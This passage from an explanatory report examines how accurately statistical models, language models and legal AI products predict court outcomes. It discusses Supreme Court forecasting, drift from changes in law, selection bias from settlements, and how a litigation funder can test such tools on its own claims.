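In FantasySCOTUS, an online league, players predict each justice's vote, and the organizers combine the predictions into a forecast for each case. The players can read commentary and wait until shortly before the ruling, whereas Stiglitz's model had to make its forecasts right after oral argument. The two winners in the table therefore didn't forecast under equal conditions.

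The league's record also shows how much accuracy varies by term. Its players predicted 83% of cases correctly in the 2023 term and 76% in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). In the 2025 term they got 54 of 57 cases right, or 95%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Repeat Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2025* (2026), which calls the term one of the most predictable its author can recall. The players are unlikely to have become that much better in a year. A model that scored 85% in the 2025 term would have a higher score than Stiglitz's 82%, but it would be ten points less accurate than hobbyists predicting the same cases.

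Josh Blackman, who founded the league and worked on the 2017 model, has given up on that model. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he writes that coding each case took too long and that an AI agent would now be far more accurate. He gives no test results to support the claim about accuracy, but researchers had started to run such tests by 2026.

Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of each case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

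Counting correct votes hides this weakness. If a model predicts the usual 6–3 split and the court rules unanimously for the side the model favored, the model gets the winner and six of nine votes right, even though it has misread the case. Feldman (2026) points out in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that a model can also get most of the votes right and still name the wrong winner. In a 5–4 case, one mistake about the deciding justice is enough. Newer models are stronger than these four and may well score higher, but a higher score wouldn't show whether they had understood the dispute or had a better idea of which justices usually vote together.

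The Economist's SCOTUSbot builds a digital twin of each justice from votes, speeches and writings. *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, an article from The Economist, calls two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" in predicting important rulings, a description that is hard to compare with other forecasters' results. In spring 2026 the bot predicted that President Trump's administration would lose its case against birthright citizenship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. The administration did lose, but Feldman notes that a newspaper analysis before the argument had already described its chances as extremely low, so the outcome was easy to predict. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited people to try to beat the language models on selected cases of the 2025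 term, but its page, *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, lists no scores for either side.

### Three products and one ruling

On June 17, 2026, National Law Review published a small test of CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé on a pending case, *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google hand over data about phones near the scene, and Okello Chatrie wanted that evidence excluded. The court did not rule until June 29, so the test has the advantage that nobody knew the outcome when it was published.

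All three products correctly predicted that Chatrie would win at the Supreme Court. They also put seven of the nine justices on the right side, and differed only about Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett:

| | Margin for Chatrie | Kavanaugh | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the products | 5–4 | Against | Against |
| The third product | 7–2 | For | For |
| The court | 6–3 | For | Against |

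Each product therefore got eight votes right and one wrong, and none got the margin right.

The three products were less accurate about what the court would decide. All three expected most of the justices who sided with Chatrie to find the search unconstitutional or to object that judges had supervised too little of it. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority held only that the police had carried out a search. It left open whether the warrant was valid, and only Justice Jackson wrote that the later steps had been unlawful. The products also predicted that the court would "reverse", but it vacated the lower court's ruling and sent the case back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*. NC Criminal Law expects that Chatrie will gain nothing,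 because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. A client told to expect a win would have been badly misled about what the ruling would mean for the conviction.

The products still deserve some credit. Fourteen of the fifteen appeals judges had voted against Chatrie, and Feldman recalls that the Associated Press thought the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants after the oral argument. The products also correctly predicted that Justice Gorsuch would rely on property rights.

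One correct forecast is very weak evidence of skill. On the figures for the 2024 term, a forecaster as good as Stiglitz's model would pick the winner 82% of the time, and someone who always said "reverse" would do so 73% of the time. The first is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as the second to get a single case right.

The three products' matching answers are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the products are likely to make the same mistakes. They had the same documents and instructions, and their language models probably learned from much of the same text. National Law Review also ran each product only once, so its test doesn't show whether any of them would have given the same answer twice.

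### Comparing scores from different courts

One rough way to compare tests with different base rates is to work out what share of a simple rule's mistakes a model avoids. Always guessing settlement was wrong for 55% of the documents in the civil cases, and the model of Lera and colleagues was wrong for 39%, so it avoided about 29% of those mistakes. Always guessing "reverse" was wrong in 27% of the Supreme Court cases and Stiglitz's model in 18%, so it avoided about a third. By this measure the model with 61% is nearly as good as the one with 82%. (The comparison is loose, because one model chose among three outcomes and the other between two.)

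A model that predicts Supreme Court decisions with skill might have none on the manufacturer's claim. Stiglitz could draw on about 9,000 votes by a small group of justices, but a trial judge may have decided only a handful of similar contract disputes. National Law Review also notes the shortage of information on lower-court judges. By the time a case reaches the Supreme Court, the facts are mostly established and the parties rarely settle. In the manufacturer's case, the witnesses haven't testified and the customer may still offer to settle.

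High-profile cases also seem easier to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial of the term. Kirill Muzyka, who won the FantasySCOTUS league two years in a row, told The Volokh Conspiracy that technical cases about statutes are generally harder to predict than high-profile constitutional ones. A dispute over late deliveries is more like the technical cases.

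Accuracy can also fall when a model is used in ordinary courts outside its training data. When Lera and colleagues trained their model on one group of states and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. A funder considering a claim in a state missing from a tool's training data should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

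## How changes in law and courts reduce accuracy

Even in the same jurisdiction, a model can also lose accuracy through drift, which is change over time in law, courts or disputes that makes patterns learned from older cases less reliable.

New laws are the most obvious cause of reduced accuracy. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to send a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used this amendment as a test question for language models in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A model trained on older disputes would have learned that an objection by email fails, which was correct at the time. A new statute usually governs only later events, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains, so for some years courts apply the old version to some cases and the new one to others. A tool therefore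 needs the date the tenant sent the email, not just the date of the lawsuit.

Courts change too, as judges retire and procedures are reformed. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained models on French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The best model trained on a single judge's rulings had an F1 score of 93 out of 100 for that judge. A model trained on many judges' rulings scored 83, despite having at least 20 times as much data. The patterns the single-judge models learned did not carry over to other judges, so such a model would presumably be of little use once its judge retired. Zambrano chose these cases because French law leaves judges unusually free to decide them, and the effect is probably smaller in contract disputes.

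New kinds of dispute also appear. The right to respect for correspondence, for example, once mainly concerned letters. Ovcharov (2026) reports in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* that after 2014, Ukrainian courts began to hear claims about the property of people displaced by war. A model trained only on earlier cases would have had no examples of how those claims were decided.

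### Why a random split hides drift

Suppose the highest court in the manufacturer's state ruled in 2024 that suppliers who deliver late lose part of the price. A researcher has cases from 2015 to 2025 and randomly picks 80% of them for training. The training set then includes about 80% of the cases decided after the ruling, so the model learns the new rule from them and applies it to the post-ruling cases in the test set. A model that a funder bought in 2023 would have been trained on none of those cases. A chronological split, which trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, is closer to the funder's situation.

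Testing a model on later cases than those it was trained on can lower its score considerably. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well one type of language model identified which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. Its F1 score, pooled across all the articles, was 0.80 when cases were split randomly between training and testing, and 0.68 when they were split chronologically. Changes over time may not explain the whole gap, since the model in the chronological test also did worse on its own training cases (0.74 against 0.80).

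An early study of this effect, from 2020, used cases from the same court. Researchers trained a separate model for each of nine articles of the Convention, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so that guessing would be right half the time. With cases from all years mixed together, average accuracy was 75% across the nine articles and 77% on the three with the most cases. For those three, the researchers then trained models on older cases and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2017. Average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and it was lower when the gap between the training and test cases was longer.

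The researchers also checked whether having fewer training cases explained the lower accuracy. They cut the mixed-year data to the size of the set that ended in 2013, and accuracy hardly changed. The result for the longest gap is less clear because the training data for that test ended in 2005 and were much smaller. For one article, there were only 112 cases instead of 356. All these models used judgments as input, so leakage may have inflated the scores on both sides of the comparison.

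Sources disagree about how common random splits are. *EUROPA* (2024) reports that legal language research generally splits data by date, while Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, writes that the main collections of legal tests split at random. Ovcharov's claim looks too sweeping, since *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a test of predicting damages awards, splits by judgment date, following earlier work that it cites. *EUROPA* also found that a random split inflated scores by 14 points on the different task of suggesting key phrases for legal documents. A lawyer comparing products has to ask each vendor which method it used. The 61% accuracy that Lera and colleagues reported for civil cases came from a chronological split, so it already reflects some drift and shouldn't be marked down for drift again.

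Even a chronological split, which tests a tool on cases decided after those it was trained on, reveals only the changes that occurred before the test period ended. If the law changed little during that period, the tool's score will look stable, but the funder will be using it on later cases, where its accuracy is untested.

### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

Ovcharov measured drift under much harsher conditions, using about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine in three periods: 2008 to 2013, before the war; 2014 to 2021, after the annexation of Crimea; and 2022 to 2026, since the full-scale invasion. Four language models predicted from the facts section of each judgment whether the court granted the claim in full, in part or not at all. Ovcharov trained each model on one period at a time and tested it on the latest decisions from each of the three periods.

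These are the macro F1 scores, out of 100, of the smaller of the two general-purpose models:

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The version trained on prewar decisions lost 20 points when classifying decisions from the invasion. Across the four models, the loss ranged from 11 to 27 points. With three equally common outcomes, guessing would score about 33.

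Part of that loss occurred because the later cases were harder for every model, not because the training data was old. Even the version trained on decisions from 2022 to 2026 scored only 60 on them. Comparing the prewar version with this one on the same cases is a better way to measure the effect of old training data. The prewar version scored 13 points lower here, and the gap ranged from 13 to 18 points across the four models. The two models that had previously been trained on legal text lost only 11 and 12 points over time, but mainly because they had done poorly on prewar cases. On the invasion-era cases, their prewar versions trailed by 18 and 14 points, much like those of the general-purpose models.

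Predicting older cases from newer ones was much easier. Three of the four models did at least as well on prewar cases when trained on decisions from 2022 to 2026 as when trained on prewar decisions. Ovcharov's explanation is that law accumulates, so recent judgments apply old statutes as well as new ones, which older judgments can't contain. Ovcharov also cites new criminal charges such as collaboration with the enemy, but these can't account for much in a set of civil and commercial decisions.

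Ovcharov continued training the general-purpose models that had been trained on prewar decisions, using decisions from the second period and then the third. Their scores on invasion-era cases rose by 17 and 19 points, to about 60, and their scores on prewar cases rose slightly. But models trained only on decisions from 2022 to 2026 did about as well on invasion-era cases and only two or three points worse on prewar ones, so the older training added little. When Ovcharov trained the models in the reverse order, they lost 12 to 14 points on the newest cases. Each result comes from only one or two runs, but the gains are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to luck.

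A commercial funder in London or New York is unlikely to see drops in accuracy this large. War is an extreme shock, and martial law changed Ukrainian court deadlines and rules on appeals. The study also tested classification rather than forecasting, since the models used facts that judges had written up.

The language models were not very good either. In Ovcharov's companion study, a much simpler model that weighs words and pairs of words was right 87% of the time when trained and tested on prewar decisions, and 69% when trained and tested on invasion-era ones. These accuracy figures come from a smaller sample with a different mix of outcomes, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores, but the gap is wide. Ovcharov suggests that the word-count model benefited from using the full text, including explicit phrases about the outcome, while the language models used only the opening.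 If so, part of its lead comes from outcomes leaking into the text it was given. The word-count model also suffered from drift, and was right about only 59% of invasion-era cases when trained on prewar decisions.

Some of the study's figures also differ between tables. The model's score on its own prewar cases is 67.2 in the table above and 64.4 in another. Such differences reach about three points, which is too little to explain a gap of 13 or more.

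### One ruling and many similar claims

British car finance shows how a sudden change in the law can affect investors. Most cars in the UK are sold on credit. The dealer typically arranges the loan, and the lender pays the dealer a commission that the customer may not know about.

On October 25, 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled for the customers in three cases about such commissions. According to No5 (2024), a barristers' chambers, the court held that dealers who arrange credit must give customers disinterested advice, and that this duty makes them fiduciaries, meaning they owe those customers loyalty. A lender that paid a secret commission was liable as the main wrongdoer. Undisclosed commissions were very common, so a huge number of borrowers could now make the same argument.

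The ruling that car dealers owe their customers a duty of loyalty lasted nine months. On August 1, 2025, the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *Hopcroft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), reasoning that everyone in the transaction is pursuing their own interests. Only Marcus Johnson still won, under a statute on unfair credit agreements. The court gave weight to the size of the commission, which made up 55% of what he paid for credit, and to documents that hid the dealer's tie to the lender. It added that failing to disclose a commission does not necessarily make an agreement unfair, so a claim that had seemed to depend on one common fact now depended on the details of each loan.

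Andrew Wrench, another of the customers, won before the first judge, lost on appeal, won in the Court of Appeal and lost in the Supreme Court. If a model had been trained on his case after each decision, the outcome in its training data would have reversed every time. The Supreme Court also declared two earlier Court of Appeal decisions on commissions wrong, which made some much older cases less reliable for prediction too.

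Katch, a Luxembourg-based funder, had invested heavily in these claims. In June 2025 it valued one of its funds at £422 million, nearly half of it in car finance, according to Legal Futures' *Top litigation funder puts consumer claims fund into liquidation*. Katch had expected the claims to settle during 2025, but in August, after the Supreme Court's decision, it told investors that the first settlements were unlikely before 2026. It said it would wind the fund down, citing delays and a shortage of cash. In October it cut the valuation to £358 million because it now expected average damages of £1,100 per claim instead of £1,973. The regulator's plans also put total compensation at £8.2 billion, far below the £30 billion expected early on (Insurance Journal, 2026). Katch said it was not liquidating the underlying investments and intended to meet its obligations.

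Neither outlet mentions a prediction tool, and people in the industry misjudged the law without one. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Tom Webster, an executive at Sentry, which supports litigation funders, wrote that the lenders' appeals were "likely to fail".

The change in the law made many of the claims smaller and slower to resolve, which a forecast limited to winning or losing would miss. Two other funders of car finance claims, Fenchurch Legal and Woodville Consultants, went into administration in 2026. Delays contributed to Woodville's failure, but it had also promised investors fixed returns regardless of what the claims recovered, and Legal Futures' *Pressure on law firms as car finance litigation funder goes down* reports suspicions of wrongdoing. The amounts are still unsettled. A tribunal has suspended parts of the compensation scheme and will hear challenges to it in February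 and March 2027, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026).

### What retraining cannot fix

Before October 2024, a model could not have learned the Court of Appeal's new rule, even with retraining, because no decided case contained it. A model retrained the following spring might have learned the rule shortly before the Supreme Court rejected it. Ovcharov's models regained their accuracy on invasion-era cases only after training on 120,000 of them, none of which existed when the invasion began.

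*ChronosLex* (2024) also trains models on one period after another, in the hope that recent cases show signs of coming changes. That may work for gradual trends, but Prior and colleagues call such methods reactive because they can't deal with an unprecedented development until it appears in the data.

A general language model can read a new statute without retraining. Prior and colleagues tested five models on 312 questions about German law. Without help, the models did badly on provisions amended after their training ended. They did much better when software worked out the date of the events and supplied the version in force at that time. Web search was less reliable, and with it the models tended to use the newest version even when an older one applied. But software can only supply existing rules, and a funder may have to decide while an appeal that could change the rule is pending.

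In that situation, the analyst can estimate the chance of winning under each possible rule and weight the two by how likely the change is:

P(win) = r × P(win under the new rule) + (1 − r) × P(win under the old rule)

Suppose the tool gives the manufacturer a 70% chance under the current rule. The funder's lawyers think a pending appeal has a 40% chance of changing the rule, which would reduce the manufacturer's chance to 20%. The overall estimate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%. The tool supplied only the 70%, and the lawyers estimated the other two numbers. For one claim, 50% is a reasonable estimate. But a funder with hundreds of claims that all depend on the same appeal should expect to win either about 70% or about 20% of them, rather than 50%.

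## Missing cases, and forecasts that change which cases are brought

A tool can be wrong even when the law stays the same, because cases are missing from its data. Selection is the difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases the tool is used on. A funder has to assess a claim at the start, before anyone knows whether it will settle, but many models learn only from claims that ended in a judgment.

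### Why clear cases tend to settle

The classic account of this problem comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Their model, as Klerman and Lee (2025) explain it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, works like this:

1. Every dispute has a position on a line, which measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if the case lies at or beyond a fixed point, the legal standard.
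2. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their case lies, with some random error.
3. Each side turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win.
4. They go to trial if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by a large enough margin:

P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

Here C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

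Suppose a trial over the manufacturer's $4 million claim would cost the two sides $1 million in total and a settlement would cost them $200,000. The margin is the $800,000 difference divided by the $4 million claim, or 20 percentage points. If the manufacturer thinks its case lies exactly on the standard, it gives itself a 50% chance of winning. If the customer places the case one standard deviation lower (roughly the size of a typical error), it gives the manufacturer a 16% chance. The 34-point gap exceeds the margin, so they go to trial. With the costs split equally, the manufacturer won't accept less than $1.6 million and the customer won't pay more than about $1 million.

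Now suppose the customer plainly broke the contract. The customer's estimate lies two standard deviations beyond the standard, which gives the manufacturer a 98% chance of winning. The manufacturer's estimate lies three beyond it, which gives a 99.9% chance. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but their probabilities are only two percentage points apart. Any payment between about $3.6 million and $4.3 million would leave both better off than a trial.

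The cases that reach trial therefore tend to lie close to the standard, with about as many on one side as on the other. Priest and Klein predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of these cases, regardless of what the law was or how strong the disputes were overall.

### What later research changed

Klerman and Lee conclude that the basic idea has held up well, since in nearly every model of litigation the cases that go to trial are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes. The 50% prediction has done worse, because it is exact only in the limit as the parties' errors shrink to zero, at which point there would be no trials. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges also end many cases by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the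 US settlement rate at around two thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

The prediction also assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose their reputation as well as money, so they have more reason to settle the cases that look bad for them and take the ones that look good to trial. Patients would then win fewer than half of the trials.

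Private information can push the plaintiffs' win rate further from 50%. A customer who knows that its own emails prove the breach will want to settle, while one whose emails clear it will hold out for trial, so plaintiffs will lose most of the cases that get there. Waldfogel explains in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that as trials become rarer, this mechanism drives the win rate toward 0% or 100%, depending on which side is better informed.

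Both accounts assume that the two sides negotiate, but many clear cases go uncontested. That may be why Lera and colleagues found that the most predictable cases settled less often than cases of moderate difficulty.

A 50% win rate is weak support for Priest and Klein's theory, because a mixture of sure winners and sure losers could produce the same rate. Stiglitz avoided this problem by examining the forecast probability for each Supreme Court case. Most were a little above 50%, and few cases looked like sure losers for the party that appealed. This fits the theory, allowing for the court's tendency to take cases it wants to reverse.

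### Settled and tried cases compared

The best evidence on selection comes from the rare studies that also include settled cases. In one that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. At those rates, if 600 of 1,000 claims involved an error, 60 of them would go to trial, along with 92 of the other 400. A model trained on the trials would then have data in which 39% of cases involved an error, compared with 60% of all claims.

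Another study used private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. Judges had stopped respecting settlements and took jury verdicts even in settled cases, so the verdicts show how those cases would have ended without a settlement. Klerman and Lee report guilty verdicts in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. But elsewhere in the same essay they describe the study's win rate at trial as low, so the direction of the difference is less certain than its size.

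The main contrary finding is more recent and comes from New York, where lawyers who work for a share of the recovery file confidential closing statements showing what clients received from settlements and trials. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, with lost trials counted as zero. Selection bias may therefore be small in some kinds of litigation. But the study compared average amounts, and two groups of claims can have the same average value even if one contains more winners with smaller damages. A funder would need evidence from its own type of case before assuming that the missing settlements don't matter.

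### 1,000 claims, 200 judgments

Imagine 1,000 contract claims. The parties settle 800 of them and take 200 to trial, where plaintiffs win half. Suppose that plaintiffs would also have won 70% of the settled claims if those had gone to trial:

| | Claims | Plaintiff wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Settled, if tried instead | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 660 | 66% |

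A model trained on the judgments will estimate that plaintiffs win 50% of the time. But a funder chooses new claims from the whole group, where the rate is 66%, so if it relies on the model it will turn down some claims it should have backed.

The model's estimate can also be too high. If plaintiffs would have won only 40% of the settled claims, the total falls to 420 wins, and the model's 50% is eight points too high. It is impossible to tell from the judgments alone which of these is true, because they are compatible with any overall rate from 10% (if plaintiffs would have lost every settled claim) to 90% (if they would have won them all).

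Testing the model on judgments held back from training won't expose the problem. Plaintiffs win half of those cases too, so the model will look well calibrated.

Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is only partial, so judgments still carry some information, and a change in the plaintiffs' win rate can reflect a real change in the law. It can also reflect a change in who sues. Siegelman and Donohue (1995), in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation*, found that discrimination cases filed during recessions were more likely to settle and less likely to succeed than those filed in a strong economy. People who can't find new work have more reason to sue over losing their old job, even with a weak case. A correction for missing cases that worked in good years might therefore fail in a recession.

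### Other gaps in the record

The terms of most settlements are confidential, so they are missing from the data. Celona, Heggemann and Seiver (2025), in *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World*, point to a Lex Machina demonstration video in which only 3 of the 149 cases relevant to the example went to trial. With three trials, a single different verdict would change the win rate by 33 percentage points. The other 146 cases may contain useful rulings on motions, but a lawyer can't learn much from them about how trials end. Two of the three authors work for firms that specialize in decision analysis, which they recommend as the better method.

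Many decisions are also missing from published collections. In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, Siegelman and Donohue (1990) compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases. They describe disputes as a pyramid with appeals at the top, and say the pyramid for employment discrimination is especially wide at the bottom. A model trained on appeals therefore uses data from only a small fraction of these disputes.

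Commercial databases differ even on simple counts. Charlotte Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, cites a study that used several legal research products to count the summary judgment opinions one Texas federal judge had issued in patent cases. The counts ranged from 9 to 32. A lawyer who bases a prediction on one product's count may be missing most of the judge's rulings.

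Lera and colleagues note that some private settlements look like dismissals and that the codes courts use to record how a case ended are frequently wrong. Their dataset leaves out disputes that the parties resolved without a lawsuit and cases that were still pending.

A funder's own records have another gap, because they contain results only for the cases it funded. Legalist, for example, can't tell from its finished investments how many of the claims it rejected would have succeeded.

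Lawyers choose their cases too, and this can skew the estimates of a tool that uses the law firm as an input. Alexander points out that a lawyer with an excellent record may simply be good at turning away weak claims. If the funder hires such a lawyer for the manufacturer, the tool may raise its estimate even though the claim has not become stronger. A higher estimate would be justified if the lawyer had assessed the claim independently and agreed to take it for a share of the recovery.

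### How a forecast changes the next model's data

Feedback occurs when a forecast changes who sues, settles or gets funding, and so changes the data from which the next model learns. There is good evidence for the first half. In a field experiment in Mexico's largest labor court, described in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave the parties to pending cases personalized predictions of the outcome. Settlement rates doubled, but only when the worker was there to receive the prediction. When the researchers intervened before workers had contacted a lawyer, more disputes settled without a lawsuit. Fewer of these disputes will appear as judgments in a later dataset, and the ones that settled without a lawsuit won't appear in court records at all.

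The models of litigation suggest that if both sides consult the same reliable tool, their estimates might move closer together and fewer cases might go to trial. The remaining trials would mostly be close calls, so the next tool would be trained on fewer and harder cases. The models also suggest that if only insurers have the tool, they could settle the claims they expect to lose and fight the rest. Plaintiffs would then win fewer trials, and a tool trained on those trials would give later plaintiffs lower chances, which insurers could use to justify lower offers.

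Funders are more likely to discover that a tool overrates a type of claim than that it underrates one. When they back overrated claims, they lose money and have a reason to find out why. But they decline claims the tool underrates, so unless someone else pays for those cases, there are no results to show that the tool was wrong.

### Novel claims and "legal endogeneity"

Alexander argues that this process could keep the law from developing, even if the tools worked as intended. A tool learns from past outcomes, so a claim that no court has accepted gets a low score. Lawyers who rely on the score turn the client away. The claim then never reaches a court that might accept it, so no precedent appears that would raise the score of similar claims. Alexander calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that past decisions come to determine which new cases reach the courts.

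The main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from Elisa B., her former partner, for twins whom Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during the relationship. The governing statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no earlier California case had raised the question. The court drew on older disputes about parents without a biological tie to the child, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and ordered Elisa to pay. Alexander thinks a prediction tool would have given Emily's claim a very low score.

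That is a judgment about what a tool would have done, not the result of a test. It rests partly on machine learning being poor at reasoning by analogy, which was a more serious limitation in 2023 than it is now. Stiglitz considers Supreme Court cases probably the least predictable in the legal system, yet Stiglitz's model forecast most of them correctly. When the model had little information, though, it tended to predict the usual outcome, a reversal, and it got only one of the term's six unanimous affirmances right. A trial court tool with little information would probably base its forecast on how similar older claims had ended, and for a new kind of claim, most of those are likely to be losses.

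A low score may also be correct. If claims like Emily's succeed one time in five, 20% is a good forecast, and a funder has sound financial reasons to decline. The harm is to later parents. A win would create a rule that helped many of them, but none of them would be paying for Emily's lawyer. This is the strongest part of Alexander's argument, because a more accurate tool would not fix this problem.

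It is less clear whether prediction tools would change which clients lawyers take. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were pessimistic about discrimination claims and were moving to unpaid wage claims, which are easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. These lawyers relied on their own sense of past results, before prediction tools were in wide use. Software might entrench that pattern or make little difference to it, and Alexander knew of no study of its effect on lawyers' choice of clients.

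A rejected claim can still reach court by another route. Some lawyers take cases to change the law, and government lawyers bring claims that a profit-seeking firm would refuse. A campaigning organization might well have backed Emily. Nobody is likely to adopt the manufacturer's claim as a cause, however unusual its legal theory. Novel commercial claims may therefore depend more on funders than novel family or civil rights claims do.

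Filed cases may settle before they produce a precedent. Stiglitz shares this concern, since the cases the law needs in order to adapt would often probably lose under existing law. In Priest and Klein's model, a plaintiff who rates the claim's chances much higher than the defendant does still goes to trial. A tool would prevent the precedent only if it persuaded the plaintiff's side to lower its estimate.

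Alexander suggests deliberately overtraining tools on novel claims that succeeded, so that the tools score novel claims higher. But a tool adjusted this way would give funders an inflated estimate of the average novel claim's chance of winning. A funder that wants to support new law could instead leave the tool unadjusted and fund some claims with low scores, knowing that they are less likely to win.

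### Whether cheaper assessment would help more people

Lawyers already turn away most people with legal problems or never meet them. Alexander cites a 2017 study in which 71% of low-income US households had needed civil legal help in the past year, and these households got inadequate help or none for 86% of their problems. Some rural counties in Georgia have no resident lawyer.

If a tool made it cheaper to assess claims, lawyers could afford to consider smaller ones. Suppose a firm spends $5,000 of a lawyer's time assessing each potential case and accepts one in ten. It then spends $50,000 on assessments for each case it accepts, which rules out a $40,000 claim. If a tool cut the cost of each assessment to $500, the firm would spend only $5,000 per accepted case. A firm could also use a supply of safe cases to pay for a few risky ones.

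Tools might reveal kinds of claim that lawyers have overlooked. Alexander describes Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in South Florida who discovered by accident that clients had unpaid wage claims, then built one of the country's busiest wage practices. A systematic search could make such discoveries less dependent on luck. But the wage claims could succeed under existing law, so such a search would help people whose claims were neglected more than people like Emily B., whose claims were new.

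There is little evidence so far that low-income clients benefit. Alexander found few tools built for them. One in Philadelphia helps prepare petitions to clear criminal records, and another, from a Pennsylvania law school clinic, checks whether someone in a child support case has grounds for an appeal. Both apply fixed rules and do not predict outcomes. Developers have little financial reason to build a predictor for tenants facing eviction, and the state court data they would need are often poorly organized.

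Lera and colleagues expect that better forecasts could make it cheaper to fund good claims, but they see a risk that the benefits will go to those who already have the advantage. For example, companies that bring large numbers of routine state-court claims against individuals without lawyers are better placed than those individuals to buy and use a forecasting tool.

The Mexican experiment comes closest to directly testing how forecasts affect ordinary claimants. It shows that a prediction can help a worker reach a settlement, and that the effect depends on who receives it. It did not test whether lawyers accept more clients when they have a prediction tool. To test that, researchers would need to know whom firms turned away before and after adopting a tool, and what happened to those people's claims. Court records don't include claims that were never filed.

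## Testing a tool on a firm's or funder's own cases

Published scores come from other people's cases, so they can't show whether a tool works on the claims that reach a particular funder. The funder can test this itself by recording the tool's forecast for each claim and later comparing it with the outcome. The scoring is simple, but collecting enough finished cases can take most of a decade.

### Recording forecasts in advance

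Suppose the analyst with the 70% forecast for the manufacturer's claim wants to know how far to trust such forecasts in future. A workable test goes like this:

1. Fix the question. People can argue afterward about whether the manufacturer "won". They are less likely to argue about whether it received at least $1.5 million, by judgment or settlement, before the end of 2029. The tool has to forecast the same thing.
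2. Record the forecast, the date, the version of the tool and the documents it received. If the tool is a language model that gives varying answers, decide beforehand how many times to run it and use the average.
3. Ask the lawyers for their own percentage before they see the tool's.
4. At first, keep the tool's forecast from anyone who decides on funding or settlement.
5. Do the same for claims the funder declines, and follow them in court records.
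6. When the results are in, compare the tool's score with the lawyers' score and with the score for always forecasting the base rate.

Loose definitions of outcomes make predictions hard to score, even in famous cases. The three legal AI products that predicted a reversal in *Chatrie* were right or wrong depending on the scorer's source, because the Washington Examiner uses "vacated" while the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) uses "reversing".

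The forecasts have to stay hidden because they can affect the results. If a forecast of a 30% chance of winning persuades the funder to push for a low settlement, it helps cause the poor outcome it predicted. Lawyers who see the tool's estimate may also move their own toward it, so comparing the two then shows little. Keeping the forecasts hidden means that the funder owns a tool it doesn't use for a while.

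Tracking declined claims reduces the selection problem in a funder's own records. Some rejected claimants will sue anyway, and the docket will show how far they got. It usually won't show what a settlement paid, so the analyst needs a second outcome that the docket does record, such as whether the claim survived a motion to dismiss. Claims that nobody filed have no known result, so the analyst shouldn't count them as losses.

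### Scoring the forecasts

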